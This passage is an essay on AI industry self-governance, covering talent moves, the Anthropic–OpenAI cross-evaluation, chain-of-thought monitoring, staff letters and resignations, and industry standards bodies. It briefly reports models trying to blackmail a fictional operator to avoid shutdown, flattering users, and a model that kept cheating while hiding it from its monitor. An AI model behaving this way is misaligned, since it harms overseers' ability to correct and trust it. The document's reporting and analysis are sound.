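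Pay rose enormously at the same time. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, replied that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale. The New York Times reported that Meta hired one 24-year-old researcher, Matt Deitke, for about $250 million over four years, after he turned down half that amount. Meta was trying to catch up and was bidding for very few people, so at most part of this pay should be treated as compensation for secrecy.

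News reports record some of the moves researchers make between companies. Seven of the eleven recruits Mark Zuckerberg announced for Meta's new group in June 2025 came from OpenAI. The Financial Times counted about two dozen people who left Google DeepMind for Microsoft in the first half of that year. MacRumors' *Tim Cook Defends Apple's AI Delay* (2025) noted that Apple lost engineers to Meta's large pay packages, but Tilley's *Why Apple Is Losing Ground in the AI Talent War* reported that money was not the only reason its researchers left. These counts cover only prominent moves and don't show what share of all researchers change employer.

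Employers can also make it harder to leave. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind held some British staff to contracts that kept them from joining a rival for up to a year, on full pay. Unvested shares have a similar effect, because an employee who leaves early forfeits them. (Agreements between companies not to hire each other's staff would go further, and raise problems under competition law.)

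Companies were still competing for researchers in September 2026. Financial Express' *'I resigned from Anthropic'* described a "seemingly endless streak of reshuffling" as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public. The older bargain survives mostly in safety research, where companies still let staff publish and sometimes work with competitors. Publishing this research gives away less of a company's advantage, since a paper on how to test a model rarely helps a rival build a better one.

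### Research that rivals do together

Researchers at competing companies can set norms without their employers signing anything. A joint paper or experiment establishes that a problem is real and shows how to measure it. It may also publicly commit the participants to caring about the problem. A company that later ignores the problem has to contradict its own scientists.

OpenAI and Anthropic went furthest in this direction in the summer of 2025, when each tested the other's models. They gave each other access through their developer APIs, relaxed some of the usual safeguards, and ran their own tests. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. On 27 August each company published its own version of *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic–OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*.

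OpenAI found that the Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. They did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into breaking its rules. On a test of factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, so they made few false statements but were less useful. OpenAI's reasoning models answered more questions and got more of them wrong.

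Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better overall. It was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, because they were more willing to help simulated users with dangerous requests, including some about drugs and biological weapons. Every model except o3 tended somewhat to flatter users or agree with them when it shouldn't. When staged scenarios gave them a strong incentive and a clear opportunity, models from both companies sometimes tried to blackmail a fictional operator to avoid being shut down.

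Each company gained favourable evidence that it couldn't have produced alone, because it came from a competitor. OpenAI could cite Anthropic's judgment that its reasoning models behaved well, and Anthropic could cite OpenAI's evidence that Claude handled conflicting instructions reliably. Both also published embarrassing results about their own models, which makes the favourable ones easier to believe. It is not known whether any customer or recruit thought better of them as a result.

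The exercise was a pilot, and neither company had promised to repeat it. The results came late, three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. TechCrunch reported that Anthropic had meanwhile cut off a different OpenAI team's access to Claude, alleging that the team had broken terms against using Claude to improve competing products. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests. A company that relies on a rival's goodwill for access can still lose that access for commercial reasons.

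*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), published a month earlier, had tried to set a norm across more companies. It brought together about forty researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, universities and safety organisations. It dealt with the written reasoning, or chain of thought, that many models produce before they answer. A person or another program can read this text and sometimes catch a plan to cheat before the model acts on it.

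The paper gives two reasons why this works. On hard tasks, a model may need to write down intermediate steps because it cannot hold them all in its internal calculations. Even when it doesn't need to, it often does so anyway. Developers could accidentally destroy both advantages by building models that reason in strings of numbers instead of words, or by rewarding results so heavily that the text drifts away from ordinary language. Penalising a model for bad thoughts is also risky. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI had shown earlier in 2025 that a model trained this way could keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

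Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to measure how readable their models' reasoning is, publish the results, and consider them in training and release decisions. Developers would give up little by doing this as long as readable reasoning worked as well as any other kind. If a less readable method made models much better, a developer that stuck to the norm would fall behind one that didn't, so competition would discourage developers from following it. The paper contained no promise to follow the norm despite that disadvantage.

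The companies shared the gain in credibility. Their researchers appeared beside independent scientists, and the paper named a danger in the companies' own methods. It probably also made the topic harder to drop, but it didn't settle the matter. In September 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported concern that OpenAI's new GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor for bad behaviour.

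### Letters, resignations and moves to rivals

Staff can also pressure their employers directly, with well-documented results in a few cases. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, and around a dozen resigned. Google announced that it would not renew the contract and then published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, a promise it removed in February 2025.

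OpenAI's employees showed more power in November 2023, after the board dismissed Altman. More than 700 of about 770 threatened to move to Microsoft. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors left. The threat worked because a company as large as Microsoft had offered to hire them all. The employees were hardly campaigning for caution. One of the directors who left, the policy researcher Helen Toner, had co-written a paper that compared OpenAI's release of ChatGPT unfavourably with Anthropic's restraint.

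A smaller protest in 2024 made it easier for former OpenAI employees to criticize the company. OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to disparage it, and its documents allowed it to take back their vested shares if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, refused to sign. After Vox reported the terms that May, OpenAI dropped them and released former employees from the promise.

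In all three cases, employees wanted something that their own employer could grant. In July 2026, staff of several developers instead issued a statement about the speed of the whole industry. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and more signed later. Thezvi argued in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the narrow request let people sign even if they disagreed about how large the risks were or when to act.

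Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's Superintelligence Lab signed the letter alongside staff. Anthropic had suggested in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI work. Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter, while Meta declined to comment. It is therefore hard to credit the staff with changing their employers' positions, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic.

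The letter may have mattered more for what rivals learned about each other. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who later started the laboratory Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that it "helps establish common knowledge" about the need for coordination. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it. That can be enough to produce cooperation in a stag hunt, though not in a prisoner's dilemma. Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI as saying that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

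Researchers give up more by resigning than by signing a statement. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling future systems, left in May 2024 and said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*. He joined Anthropic later that month. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned, citing pressure to set aside what matters most.

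Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew far more attention. Coxon had moved there from OpenAI earlier in 2026. He announced his resignation on 9 September, two months before his shares were due to vest, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He thought many people at OpenAI hadn't taken the stakes to heart. At Anthropic, he wrote, people understood the stakes but believed nobody else would act responsibly, so they felt they had to get there first.

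Former employees had issued such warnings before. This one differed, Nolan (2026) observed in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, because important staff still at Anthropic endorsed it in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for making superintelligence safe. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, also backed Coxon, according to NDTV's *Jacob's Right*.

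Company leaders appeared to respond within days. On 12 September Amodei called for slower development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported the idea. The following week OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on the standards body that Hassabis had proposed, CNA reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, saw the warnings as part of a coordinated campaign.

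Much of this was already under way before Coxon's post. Hassabis's proposal dated from July, and Altman had suggested slowing down the same month. A few hours before the post, OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, had written that "for the first time" he was wondering whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026). Hiscott and Hendrycks document a surge of public attention after the resignation, which the chief executives' statements then increased. The resignation may have persuaded those executives to speak sooner or more plainly, but no published evidence establishes that it did. The executives did not agree to slow down in the White House accord later that month.

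Leaving can also weaken the cause a researcher cares about. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that the number of people at OpenAI working on the safety of highly capable AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Some went to Anthropic, where they could strengthen a more cautious competitor, but they could no longer argue inside OpenAI. Such moves reward caution only if researchers believe that one employer is meaningfully safer than another. Coxon decided to leave the industry after working for two AI employers.

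## How industry bodies are built and what they produce

An industry body has members, staff and a budget, so it can maintain a norm after the people who argued for it have changed jobs. How much it can ask of its members depends on its design, especially who pays for it and what happens to members that don't comply. The Partnership on AI, the Frontier Model Forum and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI differ in almost every part of their design.

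| | Partnership on AI (2016) | Frontier Model Forum (2023) | Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Companies, charities, universities, news organisations | Companies that can develop or deploy frontier models at scale and have a record of safety work | Not settled; Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning it |
| Who pays | Companies and charitable foundations | Member companies | Mostly industry, under the July 2026 proposal |
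| Who sits on the board | Company representatives and independent trustees | One employee of each member company | Independent experts and open-source representatives among others, under the July 2026 proposal |
| Who drafts | Staff, with working groups of members | Staff and members' specialists, with some outside experts | Not settled |
| What it publishes | Guidance, case studies and research | Issue briefs and technical reports; members' warnings to each other stay private | Intended standards for testing, incident reports and auditors |
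| What happens to a member that fails | No penalty | No published penalty | Not settled |

### The Partnership on AI

The founders of the Partnership on AI promised companies and outsiders equal representation on its board. The first six independent trustees included Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union and Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's chief economic adviser. With an equal split, neither side can outvote the other, so a recommendation the companies dislike needs the support of at least one company representative.

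More than 100 organisations have joined the Partnership on AI. Such a wide membership includes people who notice harms a laboratory might miss, but its members are unlikely to agree on anything demanding. In 2019 the Partnership published a report listing ten minimum requirements for using software that helps American courts estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Dozens of member organisations contributed to the report, but under its disclaimer none of them had to endorse it.

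Its later work came closer to what AI companies do themselves. In 2020 it launched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI systems causing harm, which a separate non-profit now runs. Its 2023 framework for synthetic media, meaning images, audio and video that AI has made or altered, asks supporters to write case studies of how they apply it. Supporters including OpenAI, TikTok and the BBC have written them. A case study is weak evidence of compliance because the company chooses the case, but the company does have to describe a real decision.

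In October 2023 the Partnership also published guidance on releasing large general-purpose models, with stricter precautions for more capable models and more open releases. By then four leading developers had set up the Frontier Model Forum to work on much the same problem without the Partnership's charities and universities.

The Partnership has had no visible part in the plans of 2026. That June, Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* gave examples of industry-funded bodies that a new AI regulator could copy. They included the organisation that sets reliability rules for the North American power grid, the American Medical Association and the state bar associations, but not the Partnership, which Google had helped to found. This is partly because Google wanted examples that work under government oversight, which the Partnership never had. The omission also suggests that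 Google did not expect a discussion forum to grow into a regulator.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following May. CNN (2023) noted that the founders acted ahead of an expected push by American and European lawmakers to write binding rules. They gave the Forum a narrower purpose than the Partnership's. It deals mainly with severe risks to public safety, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks.

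According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, a member must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a track record of safety, and clearly intend to contribute to the Forum's work. It can demonstrate its safety record through documents, review processes and research.

The scale requirement excludes small laboratories, however careful they are. The safety criterion is harder to assess because existing members run the body that applies it, and any large company can produce the kinds of evidence that body accepts. Amazon and Meta both joined about nine months before they published safety frameworks, so the Forum did not require one. xAI is large enough to qualify but is not a member; it may have failed the safety criterion or never applied. On the public record, only the scale requirement has clearly kept anyone out.

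The board has six members, one from each company. Most work on policy, including OpenAI's head of national security policy and Anthropic's head of global affairs, and none represents anyone outside the industry. Having only industry members makes it easier to discuss sensitive matters frankly, but it also leaves nobody on the board with a duty to press for a rule that all six companies would rather avoid.

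The Forum's work on biology shows what such a board can produce. Experts from inside and outside the member companies meet every two months. In December 2024 the Forum published a classification of the tests developers use to check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. A brief in March 2025 sorted the results of these tests into three tiers, for release to the public, to trusted experts only, or to no one outside the company. Another brief, in May 2025, described an emerging consensus on how much biological capability should trigger further tests or stronger safeguards.

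Companies are easier to compare when they use the same names for tests and roughly the same threshold, so this is progress from a norm towards a standard. But the briefs don't oblige members to run any test. There is a good reason for the tiers, because a detailed account of what a model can do with a virus might help an attacker, but they also prevent outsiders from checking some of the results that matter most. The Forum has published similar briefs and technical reports on cybersecurity, protecting models from theft, and writing and applying a safety framework.

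The Forum has had more concrete results from funding outside research. Its four founders and several philanthropic donors created the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with $12 million. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. The Forum took over managing the fund after the Meridian Institute, the non-profit that ran it, announced in June 2025 that it was closing.

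One grant helped the research group SecureBio build the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus research, many with photographs or microscope images. Experts checked the questions, which measure whether a model can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong. Companies, academic researchers and regulators can all use the test, so the fund has produced what economists call a public good.

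The Forum's operating revenue was $2 million in its 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, which are small sums for the companies involved. Meta's reported contract with one researcher, Matt Deitke, was worth about 20 times the 2025 figure in each of its four years. With $3 million, the Forum can organise meetings and edit reports, but it could not rent enough computing power to test every new frontier model or hire many of the people who know how to do so.

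Under an agreement signed in March 2025, members share three kinds of information that outsiders don't get: flaws in models, such as new ways to get round their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model; and dangerous capabilities, for example in weapons or hacking. If one company discovers that a certain trick defeats its safeguards, the others can check their own models before attackers try it on them. The company loses little by passing on the warning, because knowing about a weakness in a safeguard doesn't help rivals much in building a better product.

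The Frontier Model Forum's mandate covers sharing information among industry, government and civil society, but the parties to this agreement are the member companies. The Forum gives no figures for how often they have used it. The best-known use is commercial. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were exchanging information through the Forum about Chinese competitors' attempts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. There is a safety argument for stopping this, because a distilled copy may lack the original's safeguards, but the three companies would have enough reason for the arrangement just to avoid losing customers to a cheap copy.

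### Three designs from the summer of 2026

Leaders of three Forum members proposed something stronger in 2026. Google's June white paper suggested a "frontier AI regulatory organization", funded by industry and supervised by a federal agency, that would set standards and oversee audits before release. Walker (2026), in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, described the audits as independent but voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* reports that the body would pay salaries high enough to attract specialists and that its board would combine industry and independent representatives. The article mainly criticizes Google for helping to define which harms count as AI problems, as well as how to deal with them.

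Three weeks later Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, described a body that would do more of the testing itself. It would work in stages:

1. The body sets benchmarks, and any model that meets their thresholds counts as "Frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open. Less capable models are exempt.
2. The developers of frontier models voluntarily submit them for review up to 30 days before release.
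3. Testers look for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that a model deceives people or tries to get round its restrictions. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help where national security is involved.
4. The body replaces outdated tests, perhaps every three months. It consults the developers about the tests at first, but later writes its own and keeps them secret, so that nobody can train a model to pass them.
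5. Once the procedure has proved effective, the US makes it compulsory, and a frontier model must pass before its developer can deploy it in the American market.

Hassabis wanted a large budget to pay for skilled staff and computing power, and expected most of it to come from industry. According to some accounts of the plan, independent experts would hold a majority on the board. The essay proposes only that the board include such experts and representatives of open-source developers, without specifying how many of each. It also doesn't specify who would decide that the tests had proved effective. If the developers had a say, they could keep the system voluntary by disputing the results.

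The 30-day limit is a maximum ("up to"), so a developer that submitted its model a week before release would still comply. The essay offers companies a reason to take part early, because Hassabis thought that being recognised as a "Frontier Lab" would carry prestige. Private gains like this help voluntary bodies attract members, although the best-known developers would gain least from this one. He mentioned that the body might coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough, but did not explain how.

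Dario Amodei had asked for compulsory rules from the start. His June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared frontier models to aircraft, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify before they can carry passengers. Under his proposal, any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power would have to be tested by a qualified third party for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if the results showed an unacceptable danger.

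Amodei was open to having private organisations do the testing, as long as the government authorised and inspected them. He worried that the power to block a model could be abused, and wanted it limited to the four risks, with protection against political favouritism. He and Hassabis disagreed less about who should run the tests than about what should happen when a model fails one. Under Hassabis's plan, a failure would have no legal effect until the last stage.

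They also used different criteria for which models the rules cover. Amodei's threshold is based on computing power, which a developer can roughly estimate before training starts, so the developer knows early whether it must prepare for testing. But a more efficient training method could produce a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. Hassabis's benchmarks measure ability directly, but nobody can apply them until the model exists, after the developer has paid to train it.

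In the *Financial Times* on 1 July, Sam Altman proposed a US-led international forum to set standards and assess risks. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted it to "guard against the commercial pressures that can lead to unsafe racing". Countries and companies that followed the rules would get access to the technology. One of his models for the forum was the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. Its inspectors can visit an enrichment plant and measure what it produces, but outsiders see little of what happens when a company trains an AI model in a data centre.

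In the United States, OpenAI asked for less regulation than Anthropic did, in a blueprint it published eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan cannot block a model, and that policymakers would have to build most of what the system needs to work.

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) emphasised how much the three chief executives agreed on. They all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, the US to take the lead, and the rules to apply only to the most powerful systems. Their companies already had the lawyers, security teams and government contacts that certification would require, which start-ups and open-source developers mostly lack.

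### From a federal plan to a private one

Hassabis's essay won quick support, but the support did not commit anyone to paying for the body or submitting a model to it. In *A FINRA for AI?*, Kahn (2026) listed Satya Nadella of Microsoft among those who endorsed the essay, while Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful. Even David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI and usually an opponent of regulation, preferred the proposal to direct government control. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called it excellent, although his company was asking for something tougher.

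The administration was already considering a similar plan. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop a proposal and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, would have overseen the new body as it oversees FINRA. Kahn explains this odd choice by saying that the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations. However, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission also has such power under a 2005 law, and oversees the power-grid body on Google's list. Congress gave both agencies these powers for their own industries, and it is doubtful that either could use them to make an AI developer obey a new regulator.

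The federal version never got far enough to test that. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), citing The Information, reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. No public account explains who objected or why, but the administration was divided. Axios had reported in July that the administration publicly resisted anything like a licensing agency for AI, while officials privately admitted that doing nothing was untenable. Departments were also competing to lead on AI policy. The head of the Commerce Department's centre for testing AI resigned that month after about three months in the job, and Kahn links the centre's loss of influence to these struggles.

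The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the three companies were discussing a joint body even before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies now intended to launch it on their own, without the government, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. They had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and were considering several well-known people as its chief executive. Stan adds that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and would certify outside auditors. Nobody had announced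 what it could do to a company that broke its rules.

By early December 2026 the Authority was still a plan. One news aggregator had reported a formal launch in October, but neither the three companies nor any major news outlet had confirmed it. In August, Hassabis had stopped running Google's AI work to become chair of Google DeepMind. He said he would spend more time on policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). The extra time may help the project, but its best-known advocate no longer runs the laboratory that would have to submit its models.

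The White House accord of September has since taken over part of the Authority's intended work. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball interpreted the accord as a decision to stick with self-regulation. All three companies behind the Authority signed it. They committed to hire auditors by the end of December and, CNA reported, to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. If they meet the December deadline, each company will probably have chosen its auditor before the Authority exists to certify one. The Authority would then have to approve its founders' existing arrangements or tell them to start again.

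### How far the comparison with FINRA holds

FINRA's power comes from the law. American brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and it can fine, suspend or expel them. An expelled firm loses most of its business. A private Standards Authority without legal backing couldn't stop a developer that left from selling its models. It could rely only on bad publicity and on any customers or insurers that insisted on its approval.

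The number of members also matters. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, so it can lose one without much harm. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic shared the cost of the Authority equally, the departure of any one would remove a third of its budget and one of the few companies whose models it was set up to test. The Authority would therefore have a strong reason to avoid a serious dispute with a member.

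Although FINRA has legal authority, its record with large firms is mixed. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favouring the brokers that fund it over the investors it should protect. Whistleblowers have complained that it did little about problem brokers at big companies such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that fines are too low and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay them than to comply properly. Kahn, who collected these criticisms, also cites a study by SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises on securities lawsuits. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG found at least 13 that seemed to deserve it.

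Bennett's criticism is the most worrying for AI, because he ran the system and because the leading developers are so rich. A fine that would ruin a small broker might not matter to Google. Delaying a release would hurt much more, since a few weeks can decide which company has the best model. Hassabis's plan would allow such delays only in its compulsory stage.

FINRA's rules require public members of its board to outnumber those from industry, a protection that the Authority's planners could copy without a law. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026) warn that this protection can weaken over time if the public members acquire conflicts of interest. They compare companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for ratings of their own securities before the 2008 financial crisis.

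Nguyen and Tabassi, who both used to advise US agencies on AI, identify other differences that a well-chosen board would not remove. A body that tested unreleased models from every leading laboratory would learn which of them could help to attack a power station, so foreign spies would want its files, whereas FINRA's inspections don't produce state secrets. The AI body would also have no established science for measuring whether a model is safe, while an inspector can check whether a broker holds enough capital. A model can also change after it has passed. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore have the body certify how a company tests and monitors its models over time, rather than a single version of a model.

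Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs the safety research organisation LawZero, objected mainly to the voluntary start. He understood the practical case for it, but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to compulsory rules, and independent audits of whether companies met them. Others reject the whole approach. Nader Henein, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, said that self-regulation was "not viable" because it inevitably creates conflicts of interest, and Bill Gates has called it insufficient for AI. (Cohere's chief executive has made the separate charge that the three companies are forming a cartel.)

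Defenders of Hassabis's plan can justify the voluntary period on the grounds that nobody yet knows which tests work, and a law that fixed them too early might require the wrong ones. Amodei makes a similar point about 2023 and 2024, when Anthropic preferred transparency rules because the risks were still unclear, though he thinks that stage is over. Kahn reluctantly accepts the political argument that a body modeled on FINRA may be the most the current administration will allow.

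These replies worked better in July than by late September. In July, Hassabis could answer Bengio by pointing to the final stage of his plan, in which the government would make the tests compulsory. A private Authority cannot make its tests compulsory, however good they are. It could still develop methods and train staff that a later law might use, but the companies would decide how long the voluntary stage lasted unless Congress or the administration stepped in.

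Nguyen and colleagues propose dividing the work to address the conflict of interest. Funders outside the industry would pay for writing the standards. The companies would fund shared testing equipment and commit for several years to providing money and access to their models, including unreleased ones. Institutions with a record of public service would carry out the tests. Nguyen and colleagues give two examples of such institutions: RAND, which does research for the US government, and the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-rights group.

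This is a more convincing safeguard than FINRA's board, because a company could not threaten the budget of the people who write the rules. It would also be harder to set up. Someone outside the industry would have to find the money, and the evaluators would have to recruit from the small group of specialists that the laboratories are also trying to hire. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have to give up control of the drafting, and nothing they had announced by December committed them to that.

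## Why companies refuse to join, leave, or start their own initiative

When Google, OpenAI and Anthropic design their own standards body, they decide how much control to give up. A company asked to sign a text that others wrote can only refuse, sign part of it, sign under protest, leave later or organise a rival effort. Companies usually say they chose on principle, so it helps to compare that explanation with what they stood to gain and what they did afterwards.

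### The EU code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models. The code of practice of July 2025, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. A company that refuses to sign the code must still obey the Act, without the advantages of signing. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, which would be nearly $5 billion for Meta based on its 2024 revenue.

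Meta refused to sign the EU's AI Code of Practice, although the Commission promised signatories more legal certainty. In *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*, Kroet quotes Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, as saying that the code created "legal uncertainties" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". So the two sides disagreed about the basic effect of signing, and both could be partly right. Following an approved code makes it easier to satisfy the regulator, but a signatory also promises specific measures that the Act doesn't spell out, which it might fail to keep.

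Kaplan didn't name the measures, but copyright is one possibility. The code asks signatories not to bypass paywalls when collecting training data, and to keep their crawlers off sites that authorities have identified as persistently pirating content. American authors had sued Meta for training its models on pirated books. A judge ruled for the company on the main claim in June 2025, but part of the case was still open when Kaplan spoke. Politics may also have made refusal easier, because the US administration was accusing the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Politics can't be the whole explanation, though, since Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are also American and signed.

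A third possible reason is that Meta releases open-weight models, which a developer cannot withdraw or monitor once anyone can download them. But the French company Mistral also releases open weights, and it signed all three chapters. Kaplan cited European businesses' complaints in support of Meta's decision, but Mistral evidently thought it could both complain and sign. Its chief executive had joined other European business leaders that same month in asking for a two-year pause in the Act's rules.

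Meta's earlier conduct makes its stated reason more believable. In July 2024 it said it would withhold its next multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text, from the EU because European regulation was too unpredictable. That decision lost it users, so its concern about European legal risk was real. In September 2026 Meta was still not on the European Commission's list of the code's signatories.

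Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were "clearly over-reach". The Commission still lists xAI as a signatory to that chapter only, and the company must show in other ways that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright rules.

xAI may have objected to disclosing what it trains on, and its later behaviour supports this. In December 2025 it sued California over a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets. A lawsuit costs money and draws attention to the subject, so xAI probably cares about keeping this information private. Its signature on the safety chapter is weaker evidence that it cares about safety, because a company that wanted to look cooperative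 while protecting its data would have made the same choice.

Google shared some of these worries but signed the whole code. In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, it said that departures from EU copyright law, slow approvals and requirements that might expose trade secrets "could chill European model development and deployment". It also promised to work with the Commission's AI Office to keep the code proportionate.

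That promise points to an advantage of signing under protest. In January 2026 the AI Office held the first meeting of a task force for signatories. According to *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026), its members included OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and it coordinates on guidance and technical developments. Google can therefore argue with the people who will apply the code about what its vaguer sentences require, while Meta, which did not sign, has to make its case from outside the group.

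The list of signatories has changed slightly. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 at the start, while the Commission's list of September 2026 had 21, plus xAI. The later list still included all the large developers that signed in 2025.

### Absence and departure from industry bodies

Joining an industry body involves more contact with competitors than signing a code. Members pay for shared staff, attend meetings and sometimes exchange confidential information. This may help explain why xAI signs pledges but does not belong to the Frontier Model Forum.

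Neither xAI nor the Forum has explained xAI's absence. One obvious possible reason is Musk's quarrel with OpenAI, a founding member of the Forum. Musk helped found OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and sued it in 2024, and sharing warnings with it through the Forum would require some trust. He does seem willing to sign the same texts as OpenAI, since both companies signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, the EU's safety chapter in 2025 and the White House accord in 2026. But none of those texts obliges xAI to fund a joint organisation or tell OpenAI how xAI's safeguards fail.

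Baidu, which runs China's largest search engine, became the Partnership on AI's first Chinese member in October 2018 but had let its membership lapse by June 2020. *Wired* reported that the reasons given were the cost of membership and recent financial pressure, under a headline that linked the departure to worsening relations between China and the United States. Baidu said it shared the Partnership's vision and was discussing a renewal.

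The cost of membership is hard to believe as a full explanation for Baidu's departure, since the company's revenue in 2019 was about $15 billion. More plausibly, membership was no longer worth even a small sum to Baidu. The US government had put several other Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist in October 2019, and a seat in a mostly American discussion group couldn't protect Baidu from the same treatment. Baidu doesn't appear to have rejoined. In December 2024 it was among 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance, so it was still willing to make joint commitments when the organiser was Chinese.

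Access Now, an international group that campaigns for human rights online, left the Partnership in October 2020 and explained its reasons much more directly. It said that civil society's role in the organisation was shrinking, and that it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society groups systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and similar technologies that make mass surveillance possible. The Partnership was unlikely ever to support one, because its members included companies that sold such technology.

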